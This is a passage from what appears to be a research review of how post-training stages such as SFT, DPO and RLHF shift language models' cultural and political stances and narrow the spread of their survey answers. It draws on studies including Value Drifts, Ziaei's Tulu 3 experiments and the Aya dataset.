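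The evidence that translated instructions cause the skew is no stronger. Agarwal and colleagues name Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra as models whose developers machine-translated English instruction sets. If translation restored American defaults, these three should lean toward the United States more than the others. Their similarity to American opinion exceeds their similarity to Indian opinion by 0.07, 0.01 and 0.00 respectively, compared with 0.11 for both Krutrim-2 and Sarvam-M. The comparison is rough, since Airavata and Gajendra may just give vague answers, but it suggests that translation is not the main cause. NileChat's results suggest the same, since it kept an advantage over Qwen after fine-tuning on mostly translated instructions.

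Translated examples can also carry local content if the originals have it. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans online and kept 40 values that more than half endorsed. A language model turned Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 English examples of these values, which Google Translate put into Sinhala. Fine-tuning on the examples, mixed with 50,000 general Sinhala instructions, improved two Qwen models' judgments in English and Sinhala, but an Aya model did not improve consistently. The test was built around the same 40 values, and part of the gain came from fewer invalid answers, so the result is little evidence of agreement with Sri Lankans at large. It still suggests that the content of the original examples matters more than whether they were translated.

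To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure a regional model's values after continued pretraining and again after instruction tuning. If translated instructions restore the old defaults, the model should move toward local opinion during continued pretraining and back during instruction tuning. Agarwal, AlKhamissi and their colleagues tested only finished assistants. El Mekki and colleagues tested NileChat repeatedly during its continued pretraining, but only on reading and translation.

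## What changes between the base model and the finished assistant?

Few developers of regional models measure values partway through training. For several general models, however, researchers can ask the base model, the assistant, and sometimes the versions in between the same questions. These comparisons show that post-training changes survey answers, often to the disadvantage of non-Western countries. They are weaker evidence of whether the base models were already skewed, because base models often answer survey questions almost at random.

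### American groups before and after human feedback

In the first large comparison, Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models.

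The table shows alignment scores for one of OpenAI's base models and its most recent tuned model in the study.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model matched every one of these groups, including liberals, less closely than the base model did. It leaned liberal only because its agreement with liberals fell the least. One reason for the decline is that text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, which is a poor match for any group whose members disagree. Its approval rate for Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%.

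The new lean matched the demographics of the people OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers for an earlier project, who were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian. That fits the view that the people who supply post-training data cause the skew. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. The companies also did not disclose enough to establish that their base and tuned models differed only in post-training.

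### Seven countries before and after post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to countries, using better-documented models. They tested the base models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, four assistants built on them, and three intermediate SFT versions. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had answers from all seven of their chosen countries, and measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon method.

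Llama 2 matched the United States better than Jordan by 0.3 percentage points and better than China by 1.4. In Llama 2 Chat, those gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1 points. Llama 2 matched Nigeria better than the United States by 2.5 points, but Llama 2 Chat matched the United States better by 3.5. The other assistants showed similar trends, and both base models were closer to Nigeria than to the United States. Agreement with Brazil, Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to agreement with the United States.

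Different kinds of post-training data produced the same shift. People rated the answers for Llama 2 Chat, while GPT-4 rated them for the other three assistants, so the shift doesn't depend on one company's human raters. It also doesn't depend on the SFT examples being entirely in English, since about 13% of those for Tulu 2, a Llama assistant, were in other languages, compared with 0.1% for Zephyr, a Mistral assistant.

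These figures are differences between two similarities, so they don't show whether the assistants moved toward Americans or only away from Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians. The second is a serious possibility, because the scores of all the American groups fell in the earlier study. Ryan and colleagues also used models that other developers had trained, so they couldn't test which feature of the post-training caused the change.

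### Can we trust a base model's survey answers?

A base model can look close to a country without having learned anything about its opinions, so the early closeness to Nigeria may not mean that pretraining gives models a fairly international outlook that post-training then Americanizes.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. They found that the models strongly favored particular labels, such as "A", whatever answer the label stood for. To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option, regardless of their size or the question. For example, they were evenly split on whether the person had given birth in the past year, though most people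 answer no.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem closest to whichever population is most divided, as with the question about military rule in India. Whether this explains the result for Nigeria is unknown, because the answer depends on how divided Nigerians were on the 245 questions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models with about 60 national populations on the GlobalOpinionQA questions.

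They also reinterpret the American results. Moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes give the most evenly divided answers in their demographic categories, which would explain why base models seemed to favor them. The researchers suspect that the later shift toward liberal and wealthy groups could also be an artifact of how the answer options were labeled and ordered. That is less certain, because Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they rearranged the options.

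The same doubt applies to findings that base models are politically neutral. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rozado in which most chat models leaned left while their base versions were comparatively neutral. As with Bladon and Bent's near-neutral base models, a neutral score may mean only that the model can't handle the questions.

Base models have still learned a lot about how people respond. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. It measures how much probability each model assigned to what each participant did, such as judging whether "seaplane" is an English word. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The gap widened across generations of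 Qwen, from an average effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

The assistants' more predictable output can't fully explain this gap. If post-training had only made models surer of the likeliest response, their top choice would have been right as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it was right less often. Most of these experiments have little to do with moral or political values, but they suggest that a base model's evenly spread answers to a questionnaire may reflect the format of the test more than a lack of knowledge about people.

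### From Llama 3.1 to Tulu 3

The most detailed comparison using the World Values Survey follows one model through each stage of post-training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei of Georgetown University tested the Llama 3.1 70B base model and the three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open assistant built on it. Each model received a description of a survey respondent and had to predict that person's answer to a question. The test used 10,000 answers to six questions from people in twelve countries.

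The study also measured how much a model's simulated answers vary within a country compared with real people's answers. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 0.5 means they vary half as much.

In the table, the Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. A lower Wasserstein distance means a closer match.

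| Version | Exact matches | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio, all | Spread ratio, Western | Spread ratio, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

By Wasserstein distance, the base model was closer to the survey than any other model in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Supervised fine-tuning cut the spread ratio by about half, from 1.22 to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. A large gap between Western and other countries also opened at this stage, and the later stages changed little. Controlled experiments are needed to establish how the effects of demonstrations and preference comparisons differ.

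The gap between the two groups of countries appeared in every post-trained model Ziaei tested outside the Qwen 3.5 9B family, not only in Tulu. The groups' spread ratios differed by 0.20 to 0.43 in those models and by at most 0.08 in the Qwen family. Meta's own assistant, built from the same base as Tulu 3, had an overall ratio of 0.71, so the details of post-training may also affect how much spread remains.

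Another model, Olmo 2, lost variety more gradually. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can produce answers at requested rates. Olmo 2's average distance from those rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The base model was already unreliable, and each stage made the problem worse. Some of the lost spread in simulated surveys may therefore come from a general difficulty with varying answers, not from anything the models learned about particular countries.

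### The same models after training on survey answers

Ziaei also fine-tuned two of the models on World Values Survey data, using up to 100,000 answers to 15 questions that were not in the test.

| Model and training method | Exact matches, before → after | Spread ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 49.7% → 57.9% | 0.64 → 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, SFT | 38.4% → 52.9% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
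| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 38.4% → 53.0% | 0.73 → 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reinforcement learning for exact matches | 38.4% → 38.6% | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reinforcement learning for common answers | 38.4% → 47.5% | 0.73 → 0.21 |

The gains in accuracy are smaller than they look, because giving the most common answer to each question, whatever the country, would be right 52.6% of the time. Only the Tulu model clearly beat that. Its Wasserstein distance also fell from 0.69 to 0.55, so survey training brought its answers closer to real opinion overall, even though they became more alike.

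After survey training, Tulu kept 87% of the spread in people's real answers for Great Britain and 73% for the United States, but only 25% for Kenya, 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria. On whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while the average real answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also showed no variation on this question, so the uniform answer is not just a product of the survey data.

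Survey training does not always widen the gap between countries. After SFT, Qwen had a spread ratio of 0.68 for both groups. But the method can matter a great deal. The last run in the table rewarded each answer by how common it was among people in the same country, so the best strategy was to give the most common answer every time.

Simple remedies recovered little of the spread. Sampling Tulu's answers at a higher temperature changed 3.7% of its predictions and raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Replacing a random 5% of its answers with the original Qwen model's raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out part of the test, but only from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which used survey answers from 14 countries, also reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity.

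### How much spread should a model keep?

A ratio below 1 is not necessarily a fault, because people with the same description can give different answers, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will treat them alike. From the full survey data, Ziaei estimated that the best possible average prediction for each description would have a spread ratio of only about 0.31. Tulu's overall ratio after survey training, 0.50, is above that level. But Nigeria's 0.11 is well below the 0.31 estimated for Nigeria, and Ethiopia and Kenya also fall below their own estimates. For those three countries, the model missed differences that the descriptions should have helped it predict.

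The same estimate makes the base model look less impressive. Its ratio of 1.22 is about four times what the descriptions can support, so its answers must have varied with the descriptions far more than real people's do, or varied with irrelevant details. Erratic answers for every country would also explain why the base model showed no gap between Western and other countries. Still, it matched 50% of the answers, and guessing would have matched only about 20%, so it was not simply guessing.

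The study has other limits that affect the comparison between stages. It used only six test questions. The descriptions also state values outright, such as a "strongly traditional and authority-respecting" worldview, and they are based on survey indexes that include two of the six questions. Removing those two questions did not change the study's main ordering of models by accuracy and spread. Because every description named a country, the results concern steerability and do not directly measure default answers.

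The most serious problem is that the prompt format changed at the same step where the spread fell by half. The base model received the task as plain text to complete, while the later versions received it as a chat with instructions to act as a survey respondent. Some of the fall could therefore come from the new prompt. The later versions all used the same chat format, so the small changes between them don't have this problem.

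An experiment that used the same test prompts throughout training shows that fine-tuning alone can narrow a model in this way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions with two options, one on each side of a cultural divide such as individualism versus collectivism. Each training run rewarded only one side. With SFT, the models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

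As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which option expressed the requested view. Further training only on identifying the views restored much of the lost steerability but left the default answers mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues' result shows one way that a lean in post-training data could both shift a model's defaults and make it worse at simulating other people. But they made their data one-sided on purpose, so the result doesn't show what companies' post-training has done.

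### Local norms against personal preferences

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found no general trend for assistants to put personal choice ahead of local custom more often than their base models do. We might expect such a trend if post-training generally made models more Western. The study used about 319,000 situations, built from records of social customs in up to 149 countries, in which a model must choose between a local norm and a personal preference. In one, a guest at a meal in India can either wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot.

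Instruction tuning moved Llama 3.1 8B strongly toward personal preference and Qwen3 4B slightly in the same direction. Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B moved the other way, toward local norms, and Mistral shifted more. Borah and colleagues suggest that the developers' different aims explain the difference. For example, Meta describes its training as aiming for helpfulness and safety, while Mistral mentions little beyond instruction following in its documentation. These descriptions are too brief to be used to test the idea.

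This result is compatible with the shift that Ryan and colleagues found in assistants built on Mistral. Those assistants had different post-training, and following a custom differs from agreeing with a population. A model could advise every guest to wait for the host because that sounds polite, yet still give American answers about divorce or religion. The base models also had to choose between two options, the kind of task on which their answers are least reliable. But the result counts against treating instruction tuning as a single force that makes every model more individualist.

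### Why stereotypes change so little

Yahia and colleagues' study of Olmo 2 seems at first to contradict the idea that post-training matters. Stereotypes formed early in pretraining, and post-training changed them only modestly and in no consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in Olmo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

Yahia and colleagues also disrupted a model's processing of the word for a group, such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the preference by copying in internal activity from an undisturbed run. Activity from the base model restored the assistant's preference about as well as the assistant's own activity did, and the same was true when they copied the assistant's activity into the base model. Post-training evidently left the underlying associations in place.

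But this study measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence rather than asking for its opinion, as a survey does. An assistant could assign a higher probability to the sentence about lazy Italians and still reject it when asked.

A second experiment by Ryan and colleagues fits this distinction. They tested the reward model used to train Starling, one of the Mistral assistants, on 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated strongly (0.85) with Americans' ratings in a 2023 Gallup poll, yet Starling itself ranked countries much as the Mistral base model did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that the training prompts don't cover.

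The method of measurement could also be responsible. The country rankings were based on the probability each model assigned to the possible answers as text, much like Yahia and colleagues' measure of stereotypes. For the survey questions, where the assistants did shift toward the United States, the models chose among options. A direct test would present the same value statements to every checkpoint both as sentences to score and as questions to answer. If only the answers to questions changed after SFT, post-training would be changing what the assistant endorses while leaving the associations from pretraining intact.

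## Do demonstrations or preference comparisons set a model's stances?

Post-training can set a model's stances through demonstrations, which are the example answers used in SFT, or through comparisons between answers. Knowing which matters more would help us decide whether to look for the source of cultural skew among the people who write answers or the people who judge them. In the most detailed experiment so far, demonstrations usually had the larger effect, but comparisons had far more effect when the two answers took opposite sides.

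### Tracking stances through training

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues post-trained four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. During post-training, they tested saved copies of each model on 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration, abortion and religion. The questions come from PRISM, a dataset for which people in 75 countries wrote prompts to chatbots.

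Each model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated how likely it was that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. They tracked the averages with two measures:

- Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between two points in training. If neutral answers go from 0.40 to 0.78, the drift magnitude is 0.38.
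- Drift time is the fraction of a training run that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value (within that value's 95% confidence interval).

Neither measure compares the model with any country. A model whose stance on immigration shifts from opposed to neutral may move closer to one population and farther from another, so these results show what can change a stance but give only indirect evidence of what causes cultural skew. The topics also reflect PRISM's participants, who were mostly fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe.

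### Two sets of demonstrations

The researchers fine-tuned each base model separately on two public datasets. WildChat contains users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and its English part supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 task-oriented examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The table shows the drift magnitudes for the smaller Llama model.

| Topic | WildChat: support / neutral / oppose | Alpaca: support / neutral / oppose |
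|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.12 / +0.38 / −0.26 | +0.15 / +0.01 / −0.15 |
| Abortion | −0.30 / +0.73 / −0.43 | +0.15 / +0.10 / −0.25 |
| Climate action | −0.03 / +0.25 / −0.21 | +0.10 / 0.00 / −0.10 |
| Religion and spirituality | −0.28 / +0.46 / −0.18 | +0.09 / −0.03 / −0.06 |

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on all eleven topics. When asked whether abortion should be legal and free under any circumstances, the small Llama model trained on WildChat disclaimed any personal opinion and described both sides, while the version trained on Alpaca agreed.

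The shifts came early in training. On immigration, the drift time for neutral answers under WildChat was 0.09. The researchers saved their first copy of the model at roughly that point, so the change may have taken even less training.

The models' new stances resembled those in the data. Among training examples similar to the test questions, 62.8% of WildChat's were neutral and 61.9% of Alpaca's were supportive. The two datasets also differ in size and subject matter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of these stances, but the simplest explanation is that the models imitated their training data.

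OpenAI models wrote the answers in both datasets. Santurkar and colleagues found that one of these models, text-davinci-003, leaned toward the views of liberal and well-educated Americans. Fine-tuning a model on Alpaca, which is meant to teach models to follow instructions, may therefore also import stances from OpenAI's post-training.

The examples may not need to mention opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings by party, education or religion answer 5,000 questions from each of three task datasets, one of which consisted of mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models from three families on these answers. In every comparison, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models that had produced their training answers. Auditing prompts by their cultural labels, as Sahu and colleagues did, would not detect this transfer.

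### Why ordinary comparisons changed less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 comparisons from each. They used three methods:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the traditional algorithm for RLHF, penalizes the model for moving away from its SFT version.
- DPO also uses the SFT version as a reference.
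- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and trains the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a set margin.

This table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed in the small Llama model, first during SFT on WildChat and then during preference optimization on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
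| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the later changes as minimal or absent. That description is reasonable for abortion, but on climate action SimPO removed nearly all of the neutrality that SFT had added. All nine changes were also toward taking a side.

They attribute the small effects to the data. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances and often differ only in style or tone. Suppose two replies to the eldest son with a job offer abroad both urge him to go. A rater who chooses the clearer reply teaches the model to write clearly, but not to put more weight on family duty.

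### Comparisons between opposing answers

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of answer pairs with a large difference in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the experiment the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table shows how much the small Llama model, starting from its WildChat version, moved toward the chosen stance.

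| Method | Immigration, support chosen | Immigration, opposition chosen | Abortion, support chosen | Abortion, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference comparisons can overturn stances that SFT established when they are applied through DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favors and only partly instills others. The immigration results fit that conclusion, but on abortion the model moved slightly more toward opposition than toward support.

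The differences between methods are harder to interpret because the training settings also differed. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. PPO's weak effect also depended on the starting model. When training began from an Alpaca version and favored opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and 0.35 on abortion. (The paper gives identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, so they probably belong to only one of them.)

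The results for racism show a weakness in the measure. When DPO favored answers that opposed racism, the small Llama model's measured support for racism rose by 0.18. GPT-4o may have counted agreement with an anti-racist question as support for racism. The results for immigration and abortion are easier to trust because training toward opposing stances moved the scores in opposite directions.

Models can also come to differ in values through the selection of existing comparisons. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes selecting the preference data that expresses one target value and using DPO to train a separate model for each value.

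### Why did DPO change Olmo 3?

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 project from the MATS research program, seems to contradict *Value Drifts*. It tested a released model, Olmo 3 7B, as a base model and after each of four later stages: SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's values changed most during the instruction SFT and DPO. They changed least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because Olmo's tasks at that stage had checkable answers.

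The test used 43,960 user requests, each involving a choice between two of 265 values, such as "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". A judge model scored how strongly each answer favored either value. The researchers used these scores to rank all 265 values. Values related to safety rose during SFT, which included examples meant to teach safe behavior, and fell again during DPO.

The preference data could explain why DPO mattered more here, since the paired responses in Olmo's data may differ more in values than those in UltraFeedback. But the same researchers also used DPO to train separately on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, and again found changes in values, even though HH-RLHF had little effect on stances in the other study. The two sets of comparisons may partly cancel out when used together, because helpfulness often favors complying with a request and harmlessness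 often favors caution.

Their harmlessness run also shows that the effect of preference training depends on how the two answers compare with the model's own, as well as with each other. Olmo became less safe after the run, although the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, because even the chosen answers were much less safe than Olmo's own. Something similar could happen with culture. If a model's own replies give family more weight than either of two individualist replies, training it on a rater's preference for the more family-minded one might still make it more individualist.

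The two studies also measured different things. A ranking of 265 values includes many, such as playfulness, that have little to do with stances on abortion or immigration. Because a ranking is relative, values with similar scores can also swap places after small changes in the answers that would hardly affect stance probabilities.

Refusals complicate both measures. In the Olmo study, the answers that most favored certain values, such as respect for intellectual property, were consistently refusals, so a model that refuses more often will score higher on many values at once. The researchers wrote a second test designed to avoid refusals, and the changes in values' scores still tracked how strongly each value was connected with refusal, though less closely. In *Value Drifts*, an answer that avoids taking a position counts as neutral, so a model that becomes generally reluctant to answer appears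 to change its stance on every topic.

On this reading, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. SFT on WildChat and on Olmo's instructions made models more reserved, and later training on preference comparisons made them less reserved. How much less probably depends on the data and the measure. Neither study shows whether the models moved toward the opinions of any country.

### How a small majority becomes a near-consensus

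A formula explains why comparisons can have so little effect in one dataset and so much in another. Dierking and colleagues use the standard objective for RLHF, in which training looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the model it started from. A larger β weakens this penalty and gives the reward more influence. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r, the best solution is

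π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Suppose only two answers are possible, one for each view, and the reward for the favored one is higher by Δ. Training then multiplies the odds of the favored view by exp(β × Δ). If the views start evenly split and Δ is 0.2, a β of 5 multiplies the odds by exp(1), or 2.72. The favored view's share is then 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. With a β of 20, the multiplier is exp(4), or 54.6, and the share is 98%.

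| Starting share of the favored view | Reward gap | Share when β is 5 | Share when β is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 52% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 73% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 23% | 86% |

A slight majority of raters is enough to produce a gap of 0.2. In reward models, the chance of one answer beating another is usually 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the gap, and this is 55% when Δ is 0.2. So if 55% of raters prefer the reply that tells the eldest son to go abroad over the one that tells him to consult his parents, a model trained this way could recommend going 98% of the time. If the two replies give the same advice, the raters' choices create no gap between the views, however many comparisons they make.

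The formula describes the optimum of training, and real runs often stop well short of it. *Value Drifts* sets PPO's penalty at 0.05, equivalent to a β of 20 here, so consistently rewarding one stance should have made that stance dominant. But the rewards hardly moved the model that started from WildChat. So the penalty alone probably doesn't explain the result, though Bhatia and colleagues found larger shifts when they weakened it. The low learning rate may have contributed. PPO also learns only from answers the model produces during training, and a model that almost always stays neutral produces few opinions to reward.

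Demonstrations can also enlarge a majority. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning all produced models whose answers were more lopsided than the training data on questions the data covered. This remained true when the researchers compared full distributions instead of counting only each model's top answer. Having the models reason before answering brought the shares close to those in the data. On questions the data did not cover, the models' lean followed the mix of examples when one group supplied between 30% and 70% of them, and leveled off outside that range.

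### What one-sided training does

Dierking and colleagues tested the extreme case with one-sided training, in which SFT shifted models' defaults and made them less steerable. They took the questions from CDEval, a dataset based on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They trained one copy of a model toward each side of every dimension, which gave 12 copies per model. Besides SFT, they tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

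A question counted as steerable only if the model chose each side when told to, so a model that always picks its trained side scores zero. The same rule applied to recognition, the ability to identify which answer expresses each side.

SFT shifted the model's default answers within a small part of the first pass through the data. DPO and RLHF also moved defaults toward the trained side, even when the original model had leaned the other way. Steerability and recognition declined more gradually, and a weaker penalty for leaving the original model made the loss of steerability worse. So when the data is one-sided, demonstrations and comparisons have largely similar effects.

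The models also wrote free-form answers, which showed that the multiple-choice tests exaggerated the loss at first. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for that side in their own words, though they lost this ability too with more training. A multiple-choice survey could therefore understate how well a fine-tuned model can represent another culture in conversation.

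In the final Llama copies, steerability and recognition were both near zero. Further training on recognition questions alone raised both above 90% on new questions. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The default answers changed little, so developers could restore a model's ability to present another view without deciding what its default should be.

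### Setting the mix of views directly

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep rewards from pushing out a minority view. The developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and training adds a second penalty, weighted by 1/η, for departing from it. In the two-answer example with an even start, an even target and a reward gap of 0.2, the odds of the favored view become exp(0.2 / (1/β + 1/η)). If β is 20 and η is 5, the odds are exp(0.8), or about 2.2, and the favored view's share is 69%, compared with 98% without the second penalty. With η at 5, the share never rises above about 73%, however large β becomes.

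In a preliminary test with two settings, this method let a Llama model become one-sided on the rewarded dimension while its answers on another dimension moved closer to the target mix. Developers still have to choose the target. For an assistant with users in many countries, they could aim for an even split, the average of national surveys or a different mix in each country, and each choice is a policy decision about whose views the default should reflect.

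### How much influence do raters have?

Raters' influence depends on how much the compared answers differ in values. Suppose 55% of raters in Cairo and 45% in Chicago prefer the reply that tells the eldest son to consult his parents. If β is 20 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, the formula predicts that it would give that advice 98% of the time after training on the Cairo ratings and 2% of the time after training on the Chicago ratings. But if both replies tell him to go, the raters can reward only differences in clarity or tone, so the two models might give the same advice even though their raters disagree about family duty.

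This could explain why Durmus and colleagues found that more human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. They did not report how much the compared answers differed in values, so this explanation is untested. The explanation also fits the results for Tulu 3, whose simulated survey answers lost about half their spread during SFT and changed little in later stages.

Whoever writes the answers therefore has much of the influence over a model's stances, because they supply both the demonstrations for SFT and the options that raters choose between. Both often come from other models. Recruiting raters from more countries would do little to change those stances if all the answers they compare came from a model with one outlook.

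Early demonstrations can also affect how firmly a model holds a later stance. Liu and colleagues took models that favored Democratic answers after two stages of training and told each one to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Models that had been politically neutral after SFT switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, while those that had already favored Democrats switched on 14%. Models that had favored Republicans after SFT and were then reversed switched on only 2%. But the reversed models were easier to change with more fine-tuning toward the Republican answers, which flipped 37% of their answers, compared with 26% for models that had favored Democrats throughout. After three stages of training, the figures were 83% and 28%. A stance that preference comparisons have reversed may therefore look settled in a survey but be easier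 for the next developer to undo.

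## Do instructions and preferences gathered worldwide shift survey answers?

If the people who write and rate post-training data cause cultural skew, recruiting them from more countries should reduce it. Several projects have done this, one with nearly 3,000 volunteers. Models trained on such data often handle more languages and get higher ratings from local people. But the few survey scores available show no clear shift toward the views of the contributors' countries, and nobody seems to have published a comparison that changes only who supplied the data.

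These projects can improve a model's cultural knowledge, such as what nasi lemak is, or how helpful people rate its replies. Neither improvement guarantees that the model's survey answers will match those of local people. A model could describe a Malaysian wedding correctly, in Malay that Malaysians enjoy reading, and still advise the couple as an American would.

### How volunteers wrote the Aya Dataset

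Cohere's research lab ran the Aya project to collect instructions in languages that existing datasets neglect. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. Volunteers could write a prompt with an answer, edit an existing pair, or rate other people's work. The project produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages.

| Origin of the pairs | Number | Share |
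|---|---|---|
| Newly written | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edited from other volunteers' pairs | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edited from existing datasets | 21,629 | 10.6% |

The volunteers were not a representative sample of any country. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. The number of pairs ranged from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Half of the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. One person wrote or edited all the Zulu pairs, so they can't reflect how Zulu speakers differ on questions such as family duty.

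Much of what the volunteers wrote is factual. The examples in the paper ask for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia and the author of an Acadian novel. Cohere's Command A labeled 68% of the dataset as cultural, but people using a narrower definition found far less. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) manually removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and kept 27% of the Chinese pairs, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic (457 of 14,210). A model trained on all the Arabic pairs would therefore get few examples about Arab culture, and probably fewer that take a position on religion or marriage.

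### What went into Aya 101

The volunteers' pairs are a tiny part of the Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples in 114 languages. Singh and colleagues made most of these by machine-translating 19 datasets and applying templates to 44 others. A template is a fixed sentence pattern, written by a fluent speaker, that turns a dataset entry into a question and answer.

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used parts of this material to fine-tune mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, into Aya 101, which follows instructions in 101 languages. They tried three data mixtures, each with a budget of 25 million training examples, and chose the one with the most translated data.

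| Source of training examples | More human writing | More templates | More translation (final model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Templates and other existing datasets | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Translations of existing datasets | 30% | 20% | 47.5% |
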